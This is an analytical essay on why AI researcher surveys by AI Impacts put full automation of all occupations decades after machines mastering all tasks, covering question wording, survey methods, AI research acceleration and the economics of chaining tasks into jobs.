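# "All tasks" and "all occupations" in forecasts of AI automation, and which matters more for the speed of research

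## The two milestones and what each one asks

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences about when machines will be able to do the work that humans now do. It has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. It asks the question in two ways, about tasks and about occupations. In the newest round, which came out in September 2026, the combined forecast gives machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and every occupation by 2098, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap is odd, because an occupation seems to be just a set of tasks. The survey's designers, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), called the two questions "logically similar" in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

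### The wording

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, gives the definitions of both milestones. The all-tasks milestone, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The all-occupations milestone, "full automation of labor" (FAOL), arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents also read a restatement of the FAOL condition, which says that for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more ..." than people.

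In that last restatement, the word "task" stands for a whole occupation. Someone who used the word this way would treat being a surgeon as one very large task and expect the all-tasks milestone to cover surgeons too. Whether respondents to the tasks question think of whole jobs this way is in dispute. The verbs also differ slightly. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), respondents give the probability of HLMI "existing", whereas the restated occupations milestone requires only that someone could build the machines. If this difference had any effect, it should make the occupations milestone easier to reach, yet respondents expect that milestone later.

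"Unaided" most naturally means without a person's help. A program that drafts a contract for a lawyer to correct does not do the task unaided, however much time it saves her. It is less clear whether supervision counts as help. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes research work that AI systems complete on their own while people supervise at a high level. A strict reader would say that the supervisor is still helping, while a lenient one would answer that human employees also have supervisors and are still considered able to do their jobs.

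"Better and more cheaply" requires a machine to beat human workers on both quality and cost. A robot that sews a wound more neatly than a surgeon but at ten times the cost fails, as does a cheap one that sews it worse. The phrase doesn't specify whether the machine must beat typical workers or the best ones, though the history of the definition helps a little. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues started from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which the machine had to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They deliberately made this harder by changing "most" to "every" and "at least as well" to "better", and by adding the cost requirement. They also replaced professions with tasks.

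The all-tasks milestone is reached only when machines can do the last remaining task, no matter how much earlier they could do the others. The all-occupations milestone depends on the last occupation in the same way. Neither date is therefore a forecast of when machines could do most work, or the work of a typical employee. A respondent may expect nearly everything to become automatable in the 2030s and still give a date in the next century because they expect one task or occupation to take that long.

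### Feasibility, adoption and the human advantage

Both definitions come with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," which tells respondents to estimate when machines could do the work rather than when people will actually use them for it. Suppose a machine performs surgery better than surgeons do and at lower cost, but regulators have not licensed it and patients refuse it. Surgery would then be fully automatable by the survey's definition, even with every surgeon still at work. AI Impacts repeats the reminder in the occupations version, when it asks respondents to name an occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable.

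For narrow tasks such as folding laundry, AI Impacts gives a more exact test. A task is feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to", and respondents should ignore whether the laboratory would choose to. The two big milestones have no such test, and their cost condition somewhat blurs the line between feasibility and adoption. Firms often don't adopt a machine that works because of the costs of insurance, installation and retraining staff. A respondent who counts these costs under "more cheaply" is partly forecasting adoption, without disobeying the instruction.

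A further instruction, the human-advantage exclusion, removes some features of work from the comparison: "Ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", for example "being accepted as a jury member". The occupations version is the same, with "occupations" in place of "tasks". A juror has to be accepted by the court, listen to evidence, argue with the other jurors and vote. The respondent ignores the need for acceptance and judges the rest. Although no court would seat it, a machine that weighed evidence better and more cheaply than jurors do would meet the standard.

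The exclusion removes only aspects of work, so machines must still be able to do jury service, except for the part that only a human can supply. That part is fairly easy to separate for a jury, but it is much harder to say what remains of hearing confession or sitting with the dying without whatever depends on a person being present. The single example gives respondents little guidance on how to separate the two.

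### Tasks, occupations and the clergy

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as a delivered sermon or a repaired pipe. An occupation is a kind of paid job, such as surgeon or priest, and it carries responsibilities and a certain standing as well as tasks. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database describes occupations partly by listing their tasks. O\*NET OnLine lists 21 tasks for clergy, a category that includes priests, rabbis, imams, bishops and chaplains. Some are religious, such as "Administer religious rites or ordinances" and "Prepare and deliver sermons or other talks". Others could also belong to a different occupation, such as fundraising, ordering supplies and supervising volunteers.

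The 21 task statements for clergy vary widely in scope. Reading from a sacred text takes minutes and has a clear end, while finding ways to enlarge the congregation may occupy a minister for a whole career. The task list also leaves out things that O\*NET records under separate headings. These include broader activities, such as resolving conflicts, and the conditions of the job, such as how much freedom clergy have in their decisions and how responsible they are for others' work.

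Tasks also recur across occupations. O\*NET OnLine's *Job Duties Custom List 21-2011.00* matches the clergy's task of counselling people about their spiritual, emotional or personal needs with tasks in other occupations, such as crisis intervention and helping clients to overcome dependencies. A machine that counselled well would take over part of several occupations without taking over all of any one.

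Researchers who measure what AI can do often start from such lists. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. Results of this kind cover individual tasks, and only those a language model can attempt in writing, which excludes hospital visits by clergy. A claim about the clergy as an occupation requires a further assumption about how the tasks add up to the job.

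The AI Impacts definitions don't mention O\*NET. Respondents decide for themselves what counts as a task in "every task", and it may be smaller than an O\*NET statement or as large as running a parish. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used O\*NET categories only afterwards, in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, to sort the occupations that respondents had named as likely to be among the last.

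A job is partly automated when machines do some of its tasks and people do the rest. Bank tellers are the usual example. Cash machines took over handing out cash, but banks still employed tellers. The example long reassured economists, though Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that they now give more weight to severe disruption. In a newer example, some research staff at AI companies delegate all their coding to AI systems and still work as researchers, as Chan and colleagues note.

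The claim that machines can do all the tasks in a job is stronger. For the clergy, this would mean all 21 task statements, from the sermon to the building maintenance. The claim that a machine can do the job itself seems stronger still. A minister has to decide whether the hospital visit comes before the budget meeting, remember in March what she promised a widow in January, and answer for the result. If deciding, remembering and answering are themselves tasks, then a machine that can do all the tasks can already do the job; otherwise, the job involves more than its tasks. Full automation in the survey's sense is the claim about the job itself, and the human-advantage exclusion still applies. The claim is about feasibility, so it could come true while all 262,000 clergy whom O\*NET counted as employed in 2024 kept their jobs.

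### Research acceleration

Forecasters are interested in research more than any other kind of work, particularly research on AI. Research acceleration is the factor by which AI multiplies the rate of research progress that people would achieve alone. At a factor of *a*, work that would take people *T* years takes *T*/*a* years, so at a factor of 2, two years of work would take one.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI development, calls this factor the "AI R&D progress multiplier". It puts the multiplier at 250 for an AI system vastly better than the best human at AI research. It also estimates that people working without AI would need 95 years of software research to get from such a system to one much better than the best human at every cognitive task. At a constant multiplier of 250, those 95 years shrink to 0.38 years, or about four and a half months.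 The forecast's 80% interval for the 95 years runs from 2.4 years to a million years, so the example is useful for little beyond showing the arithmetic.

Forecasters do not all measure speed-ups against the same baseline. METR (2025), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave forecasters a scenario in which, for two years before 2029, every four months bring as much progress as one year did between 2018 and 2024. That is three times the earlier pace. METR measures progress in "effective compute", the factor by which developers would have had to increase their computing power to match the newer model with the older algorithms. Buying more computers therefore counts as progress, as does improving algorithms, and companies could in principle triple the pace on this measure by buying enough chips, with no help from AI. Research acceleration in the narrower sense excludes such purchases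 and counts only what AI itself contributes.

METR had to distinguish these when it examined Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In a November 2026 report, it found that Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in the preceding year. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the speed-up to AI, which still worked mainly as an assistant to human researchers. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, and that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number, which makes the attribution hard for outsiders to check.

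Forecasters worry, and some are excited, that AI may speed up its own development. AI that does part of the research brings the next model sooner, and that model can do a larger part. Chan and colleagues stress that developers can use a software improvement in research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, decades of progress could happen in years if each advance makes the next one easier, though experts disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development so dramatically. The rate of progress matters in practice because it determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whom ETV Bharat quotes in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

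The speed of research also affects the dates of both milestones. Suppose one of them is 30 years of research away at today's pace, and the pace doubles after 5 years. The remaining 25 years of work then take 12.5 years, so the milestone arrives after 17.5 years. Anyone who names a year for HLMI or full automation of labor has therefore made some guess about the speed of research along the way, perhaps without noticing.

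AI Impacts also asks its respondents about acceleration under two different conditions. In one question, they assume that HLMI exists and estimate how likely it is that technological improvement then speeds up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years and within thirty. In another, they judge an argument that begins "If AI systems do nearly all research and development" and ends with technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The argument's condition is much weaker than HLMI, because AI systems could meet it without being able to do work outside research and development, such as wiring a house.

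## How large the gap is, and how much of it comes from the questions

In all four rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the forecast for "all occupations" was more than fifty years later than the forecast for "all tasks". The table shows when the combined forecasts reach a 10% and a 50% chance of each milestone. The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, the 2024 dates from Portfolio, and the numbers of respondents from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

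| Survey | Respondents | Every task, 10% | Every task, 50% | Every occupation, 10% | Every occupation, 50% | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | – | 2042 | – | 2098 | 56 years |

Some accounts give dates that differ by a year or two. The 2016 survey's date for occupations is sometimes given as 2136, a round 120 years after the survey. AI Impacts first published the 2022 survey's date for tasks as 2059, then revised it to 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning.

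The gap has almost halved since 2022, from 104 years to 56, because researchers have cut both expected waits by about half. The 2022 respondents expected to wait 38 years for machines that can do every task and 142 years for machines that can do every occupation, which is 3.7 times as long. In 2024 the waits were 18 and 74 years, or 4.1 times as long, so the gap hasn't shrunk relative to the waits.

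The gap also shows up at near dates. In 2023 the forecast reached a 10% chance after 4 years for tasks and after 14 years for occupations, a ratio of 3.5. People's difficulty in thinking sensibly about the 22nd century can't explain the whole gap, because these estimates only require judging what might become possible by the 2030s.

The occupations date is much less stable than the tasks date. It moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier by 2023, while the tasks date moved by 1 year and then by 13. This is partly because fewer people answer the occupations question, which had 97 answers in 2016, 202 in 2022 and 774 in 2023, compared with 259, 461 and 1,714 for the tasks question.

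### From individual answers to one date

AI Impacts assigns respondents to the two questions at random, so those asked about all tasks and those asked about all occupations should hold much the same views about AI. A gap this large therefore has to come from what they read, including the wording of each question and the questions before it.

Random assignment also makes the low response rates less of a problem for this comparison. In 2023, AI Impacts emailed people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 15% of them replied. In 2024 it got 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake, as Portfolio reports. People in industry were only 61% as likely as average to reply in 2023, and the designers of the 2024 survey think that it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now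 publish less at these venues. This could bias estimates of what the whole field believes. But if the people who reply expect unusually slow or fast progress, they do so in both groups, so the difference between the groups is still due to the questions.

Within each group, AI Impacts also varies the form of the answer. Half the respondents get three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take for the milestone to become that likely. The other half get three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimate the probability that the milestone arrives within each. AI Impacts calls these versions "fixed-probabilities" and "fixed-years". Both are ways of requesting the same information, but in 2023 the fixed-probabilities respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the fixed-years respondents. AI Impacts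 doesn't know which version is more accurate and weights them equally.

This format effect can't create the gap between tasks and occupations, because both questions use both formats. For scale, this logically irrelevant change can double the expected wait, and the gap to be explained is a factor of about four. The formats also differ slightly between the two questions, because the longest period in the tasks question has been 40 years instead of 50 since a mistake in an earlier survey. This seems unlikely to matter much.

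Other changes of wording in the same survey had little effect on the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about human extinction and similarly bad outcomes in four different ways, and the median answers were all 5% or 10%, according to its FAQ. Adding research on biased models to a list of examples of AI safety research made no detectable difference to how much safety research respondents wanted. Rewording a question doesn't always change these researchers' answers much, so the difference between "tasks" and "occupations" needs a more specific explanation than a general sensitivity to wording.

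#### Fitting a curve

Each respondent gives three points, each pairing a year with a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve from the gamma family to these points. Every curve in the family starts at zero probability and climbs towards 100%. One parameter sets the curve's shape, and another sets how far it stretches out in time. In the simplest case, the chance that the milestone has arrived after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/*θ*), where *θ* is the average wait.

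Suppose that someone in the fixed-years group in 2023 gave all occupations a 7% chance within 10 years, 13% within 20 and 30% within 50. The simple curve with an average wait of 140 years fits these answers almost perfectly. It reaches 50% after 97 years, in 2120, although this person gave no estimate for any year after 2073. If the answers had been 6%, 11% and 25%, the same method would have given a date of about 2143. The answers differ by at most five percentage points, which is within the range of what someone might say on a different day, but the date moves by more than two decades.

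For the fixed-years half of respondents, any date after 2073 is an extrapolation. The curve also has to reach 100% eventually, so the method assumes that everyone believes the milestone will arrive at some point. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities half can and do name years in the 22nd century. In the 2016 survey, their median answers for all occupations were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%, according to Grace and colleagues. These answers don't depend on a curve, although such round numbers look more like ways of saying "a very long time" than like estimates.

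#### Averaging the curves

AI Impacts combines the individual curves by taking the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each year. The published 50% date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%. A minority of strong sceptics can make that date much later. Some respondents write "never" or "infinity", which AI Impacts records as 100 million years. If 20 of 100 respondents do this, their curves stay at practically zero, and the mean only reaches 50% once the other 80 average 62.5%. With 40 such respondents, the other 60 have to average 83%. The published date is then near the year by which everyone else is fairly sure, much later than the year in which they think the odds are even.

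Averaging will widen the gap if respondents are more likely to believe that some occupation will never be automatable than that some task won't. The 2016 results are consistent with this, since the median answer for occupations was 100 years, which corresponds to 2116, while the combined forecast gave 2138. However, that difference may come from the fixed-years respondents, who usually give later dates. Averaging doesn't produce the whole gap, because even the median answer of 100 years is more than double the 45 years that the combined forecast gave for tasks in the same survey.

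Grace and colleagues tested the change in the occupations date between 2022 and 2023 (*p* = .0052), and their result is easy to misread as a test of the gap. They used Yuen's test, which compares averages after discarding the most extreme answers, and applied it only to respondents in the fixed-probabilities version. On this measure, the expected date moved 38 years earlier (95% confidence interval: 13 to 62 years). If opinion hadn't changed between the two surveys, a difference this large would turn up about once in 200 tries, so the drop from 2164 to 2116 was probably more than noise. The wide interval also shows how imprecise the occupations date is, even with hundreds of respondents.

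Fitting and averaging both require choices that another analyst might make differently. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines these choices for the 2023 survey and also combines the answers to the two questions into a single forecast, which reaches 50% in 2073. Combining them is reasonable if both questions are about the same event and each wording biases the answers in a different direction. If the questions are about different events, the combined forecast doesn't apply to either one. The year 2073 is also 50 years after the survey, the last year that any fixed-years respondent considered.

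### Surgeons, AI researchers and the last occupation

People who get the occupations question first estimate when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher will be automated. They then name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and finally estimate when labor will be fully automated.

Grace and colleagues reported that the combined forecast in the first survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at driving trucks by 2027, working in retail by 2031 and working as surgeons by 2053. AI researcher came last of the four occupations. The 2023 respondents again put surgeons and AI researchers far behind truck drivers and retail workers, and later than any of the 39 individual tasks in the survey. The combined forecast put the last of those tasks, solving a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, 27 years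 away, so surgeons and AI researchers both have dates after 2050.

The date for *all* tasks was 2047. Together, these forecasts imply that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people when they still can't do the job of an AI researcher. The gap between tasks and occupations therefore appears even for a single occupation, the one the respondents know best.

Forecasts about AI research show the same pattern. They put an even chance on an AI system being able, by 2042, to take a one-sentence question, carry out a machine learning study and write it up for a leading conference, and on one being able to replicate a published study by 2035. Both dates are well before the one for the whole job. Some of that difference is reasonable, because the paper only has to be good enough for acceptance, while the occupation question requires a machine that beats human researchers on quality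 and cost. But the question about all tasks, with its forecast of 2047, sets the same high standard as the occupation question, so a difference in standards can't explain why its date is earlier.

Forecasts for the four jobs also changed by very different amounts between 2022 and 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Using the same test as before, Grace and colleagues found practically no change for truck drivers. The date moved about 3 years earlier for retail salespeople, about 6 years earlier for surgeons, and 22 years earlier for AI researchers (with an interval from 9 to 35 years). About one in ten people in the fixed-probabilities version left the AI researcher question blank, making it the most skipped question in the survey, possibly because it was the hardest to answer.

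When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they mostly chose intellectual work. The most common O\*NET job families among their answers were computing and mathematics (91), the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and arts, entertainment and sport (39). Clergy belong to the community and social service family, which was not in the top five. Over half of the answers in these five families were in computing, mathematics and science, which are the respondents' own line of work or close to it. People know the difficulties of their own jobs better than those of other jobs, so this list may reflect who took the survey as much as which jobs are hard to automate.

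Respondents also gave a date for automating the occupation they named. Between 2022 and 2023 that date moved 32 years earlier, nearly as much as the 38-year shift for full automation of labor. This suggests that people estimate the date for all occupations as the definition requires, by thinking of the hardest occupation to automate and judging how long that will take.

### Testing the explanations

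Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for the gap, and according to Portfolio the survey's designers were still unsure after the 2024 round. They have suggested several features of the questionnaire that could contribute to it, but the survey's results make some of these explanations much less plausible than others.

**Disruption.** Only the tasks question tells respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so someone who expects a world war or an economic collapse to hold up science might give a later date for occupations. But this probably explains very little of the gap. The 2023 forecast for all tasks was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so it was probably around 30% by 2037, compared with 10% for all occupations by the same year. If disruption were the only difference between the two questions, respondents would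 have to believe that it would prevent two thirds of the cases in which the milestone would otherwise have arrived by 2037. They would also have had to think of this without a prompt, because the people who answered the occupations question never saw the sentence about disruption. A median estimate of 5% to 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI doesn't suggest that they were so gloomy about the next 14 years.

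It is more plausible that the earlier questions affect the answers. Someone who has just thought about surgeons and AI researchers, and then tried to think of the hardest job, will approach the question differently from someone who reads "every task" and pictures a typical one. Examples can greatly change forecasts. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates' estimates of the risk to humanity from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether the question included examples of other unlikely events.

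If order is the cause, the tasks date is at least as suspect as the occupations date. The all-tasks milestone depends on the hardest task, and people who don't think of that task will guess too early. In the 2023 results, the date for all tasks (24 years away) was earlier than the date for one particular task, the unsolved mathematics problem (27 years away). This is only weak evidence that people guessed too early, because most of those who dated all tasks had not dated that problem, and a problem no human has solved is arguably not among the things machines must do better than human workers.

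The order of the questions can't be the whole explanation either. Respondents estimated when the job of AI researcher could be automated before they were asked to name the hardest occupation, and their estimate was already later than the other group's estimate for all tasks. AI Impacts kept most of the questions identical across its four surveys so that it could compare the years. The repeated results therefore show that the gap is reliable, but not what causes it.

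The gap may reflect pessimism about robots, if respondents thought of tasks as mental work only and of occupations as including work with the hands. This explanation fits surgeons well but fits badly with the rest of the list of occupations expected to be automated last, in which programmers, mathematicians and scientists outnumber everyone else and no family of manual trades reaches the top five. The survey's list of 39 tasks also includes physical ones, such as folding laundry, assembling LEGO and outrunning the fastest humans over five kilometres on two legs. The 2023 respondents expected a machine that can install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, sooner than one that can prove publishable theorems.

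Alternatively, respondents may picture a task as short and well specified, like the items in the survey's list, and an occupation as a long stretch of vague responsibilities. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, meant "task" in its broadest sense, including whole occupations, so the date for tasks could never be earlier than the date for occupations. The respondents evidently didn't read it that way, or didn't think it through.

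Of the explanations in the questionnaire, this one fits the most results. It accounts for the early date for writing a machine learning paper and the late date for being a machine learning researcher. It also explains why the gap appears at the 10% dates, since machines could be able to do a well-specified task in a few years without being able to do any whole job. We can't tell from the survey whether the people who think this way are making a mistake. They may have failed to notice that "every task" includes the long and vague ones, or they may believe that a job involves something beyond its tasks.

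**Adoption.** Both questions tell respondents to think of feasibility, but some may forecast adoption when asked about "full automation of labor", because it sounds like a change in the economy, while "high-level machine intelligence" sounds like a property of a machine. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes full automation of labor as a milestone that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". A reviewer made this mistake with the paper at hand, so a respondent who spends about 16 minutes on the whole survey could make it too.

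Even so, slow adoption is a poor explanation for the late dates respondents gave for AI researchers. A laboratory doesn't need a licensing board's approval or a patient's consent to use a program that does research, and the employers are the same companies that build the AI. If respondents were adding years for slow adoption, they should have added very few for this job and many for surgeons and truck drivers. Instead, they put truck drivers early and AI researchers very late. It remains possible that respondents mistakenly counted adoption time only on the final question, which uses the words "full automation", and that this adds some decades to their answers there.

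### How to find out

AI Impacts has so far randomised which milestone people date and in which format, but not the surrounding text and questions. Varying these too would help distinguish between most of the explanations, since they imply different results. One group could get the occupations question without the four jobs and the request to name a last one. If their date fell to around that for tasks, question order would be the cause. Another group could get the occupations question with the sentence about undisrupted science, which by the estimate above should hardly change the answers. A third version could state in the tasks question that a task may be as large as running a hospital department for ten years, to show how much of the gap depends on a narrow reading of "task". To measure how far answers about feasibility slip towards adoption, AI Impacts could ask for two dates, one for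 when machines could do every job and one for when they will be doing it. People who can express their doubts about adoption in a separate answer are less likely to let them affect the date for feasibility.

The most informative experiment would be to ask the same people both questions, in random order. Some would notice that their dates conflict and change one, and their choice would show whether they thought the early or the late date was careless. Others would keep dates that are decades apart, and researchers could then ask them what a machine that does every task would still be unable to do. One weakness is that people who see two similar questions side by side tend to assume that the questioner wants different answers, or make their answers agree to look consistent. Comparing each person's first answer with the answers of people who saw only one question would reveal some of this.

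These experiments need large samples. The comparison of 2022 with 2023 used the fixed-probabilities half of 202 and 774 respondents, and its interval was still 49 years wide. A new version of the question with one or two hundred respondents would therefore only reveal effects of several decades. The gap is several decades wide, so an experiment of this size could detect a cause of most of it, but not one that adds ten years.

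Some of the work needs no new survey, because AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers for 2023. The people who gave dates for full automation of labor also named an occupation they expected to be automated last. If those who named surgeons or athletes gave much later dates than those who named mathematicians, the explanation from physical work would be worth reconsidering. One could also count how many people answered "never" to each question to find out how much of the gap comes from averaging.

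### Other surveys

Other forecasts offer a rough outside check. A survey from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has a median of 2030 for a milestone about tasks. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked about an AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert on its panel expects this by 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of past predictions, by 2047. The occupation date is again later, this time by about 20 years.

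The institute's date, however, assumes that the milestone arrives before 2100. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree by then that it has arrived. An even chance by 2050 under this condition is roughly a 40% chance overall, so the unconditional median would be later. The definition leaves out physical work, which makes the milestone easier to reach, but it also compares the machine with the best tenth of professionals, which makes the milestone harder to reach than a comparison with typical ones would.

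The bigger obstacle is that different people answered the surveys. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, describes AI Digest's 2025 survey as a way to track "something akin to an 'AI 2027 worldview'", in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. People who seek out a survey from these circles probably already expect fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute recruits a panel and questions it repeatedly. According to Portfolio, the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

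AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 for all tasks, 12 years later than the AI Futures median for a milestone that also concerns tasks. If the two definitions are similar, differences in who answered and when could account for 12 of the 20 years between AI Futures and the Forecasting Research Institute, leaving only 8 for the difference between tasks and occupations. On occupations, the institute's panel gave 2050 and AI Impacts' respondents gave 2098. Excluding physical work and arrivals after 2100 must account for part of that 48-year gap. But the panel's answers show that people can consider every desk job, one profession after another, and still expect machines to master them around the middle of this century.

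## Whether automating every task means automating every occupation

The expectation that the two milestones should arrive at about the same time rests on a short argument:

1. An occupation is a set of tasks.
2. Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.
3. So machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

Even if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it doesn't follow that they can do every occupation better and more cheaply, because what is true of every member of a set may not be true of the set. A football team can have the better player in every position and still lose because its players don't pass the ball. The conclusion does follow if an occupation is itself a task. Otherwise, the argument must also assume that whatever does each of an occupation's tasks better and more cheaply also does the whole occupation better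 and more cheaply. That assumption depends on how the tasks fit together, and it could be false.

### If an occupation is itself a task

On the broad reading of "task" that Katja Grace intended for the survey, machines that can do every task can do every occupation too, so for any year *y*

P(every task by *y*) ≤ P(every occupation by *y*).

The two forecasts of 2024, which put the date for tasks 56 years earlier, therefore can't both be right on this reading.

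Machines could master every occupation and still be unable to do every task, because some tasks belong to no occupation. Jury service, the example in the survey's instructions, is one. Others are bringing up one's own children, settling quarrels with neighbours and deciding which of a dead parent's belongings to keep. The definition compares machines with "human workers", so it could be read as covering only paid work. Even then, the occupations milestone is easier to reach, because a machine can do a job better than people overall while doing part of it worse. For example, a driverless taxi that is safer than a cab driver and charges half the fare does the job better and more cheaply, even if it handles suitcases badly.

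### Reliability over many steps

Suppose instead that tasks are small, like most of the items in the survey's list, and that we judge each one separately, with a clean start and a clear end. A job may then need 20 of them in a row. If a machine succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and failures are independent, it completes all 20 with a probability of 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. As Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, describes this kind of production, in which a weak link lowers the value of the whole effort.

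Errors compound for people too. A worker who gets each step right 98% of the time completes all 20 only 67% of the time. If the machine is more reliable at every step and nothing else differs, it is also more reliable over the whole sequence, so compounding alone doesn't refute the argument. The argument fails if people repair their own mistakes. Suppose the worker later notices and fixes nine out of ten of her mistakes. Only 0.2% of her steps then stay wrong, and she completes the sequence 96% of the time. The machine is then worse at the whole job even though it is better than she is at each of the 20 tasks. Tests of single steps don't measure her ability to notice at step 12 that something went wrong at step 5.

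Whether a success rate of 82% is good enough also depends on what a failure costs. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model an employer who lets AI run several steps in a row while a person checks only the final result. If the result is bad, the AI starts again. When one check takes time *t* and the steps succeed with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, the expected human time is

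*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ).

For 20 steps with a 99% success rate per step, this comes to 1.22 *t*, so failures add 22% to the checking, which many employers would accept. At 90% per step, only 12% of attempts succeed, and the person has to check more than eight results on average to get a good one. The formula works for a draft contract, which the AI can write again, but not for an operation on a patient or any work in which the checker can miss a failure.

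Measured success rates are still far below 99%. Mertens and colleagues found that, on text-based tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, language models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. They expect 88% to 97% by 2030 if recent trends continue. A person could do five such tasks in a working day. If each task depended on the one before and nobody corrected any errors, a model would complete all five 17% of the time at a 70% success rate, and between 53% and 86% of the time at the rates projected for 2030. Success here means minimally sufficient quality, which *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, by Krass, describes as a 7 on a nine-point scale. The survey's milestones instead require machines to do better than people.

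### The cost of handing work over

Machines can also be cheaper than a person at every task in a job but more expensive for the job as a whole. For example, a job might have five tasks that each cost 10 when a person does them and 8 when a machine does. If each task needs a different machine, and passing the work from one machine to the next costs 3, the whole job costs 52 with machines and 50 with a person.

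| Who does the job | Five tasks | Handovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Five separate machines | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| One machine | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The machines save 10 on the tasks but need four handovers, so they reduce the total cost only if each handover costs less than 2.5. Much of that cost comes from explaining what the client wants and what has already failed. Better AI can lower it without automating more tasks, and employers may then divide up jobs differently, as Gans (2026) argues in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*.

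The last row of the table considerably weakens the objection. Handovers protect people in partly automated jobs, where work has to go back and forth between them and the machine. A single machine that can do all five tasks doesn't need to hand work to anyone, so that protection disappears.

Handovers can even make a job automatable before all its tasks are. Suppose the single machine needs 12 for the third task, which a person still does for 10. Bringing in the person saves 2 but adds two handovers at 3 each, so the total is 48, compared with 44 if the machine does everything. Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme example with three steps. AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time, and a person does it more cheaply. Giving each step to whoever does it more cheaply in isolation costs 35.4. Letting AI run all three steps with one check at the end costs 15.6, because AI is reliable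 at the other two steps and the person no longer has to do the expensive first one. A person still does the check, so the machine isn't "unaided" in the survey's sense, but it has taken over a step that people do better.

In the same model, the order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues take two steps at which AI succeeds 70% of the time and two at which it succeeds 30% of the time. If the two kinds alternate, the employer does best to use no AI, at a total cost of 28. If the two 70% steps are consecutive, AI does both with a single check and the total drops to about 24. O\*NET lists an occupation's tasks but not their order, so for part of their evidence Demirer and colleagues had a language model put them in order. They also used descriptions of business processes in which practitioners had recorded the order themselves. In both sets of data, AI was more likely to do a given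 kind of step where it also did the neighbouring ones.

### The last task left to a person

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker with limited time to Kremer's idea that the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together. Each task that a machine takes over leaves the worker more time for the others.

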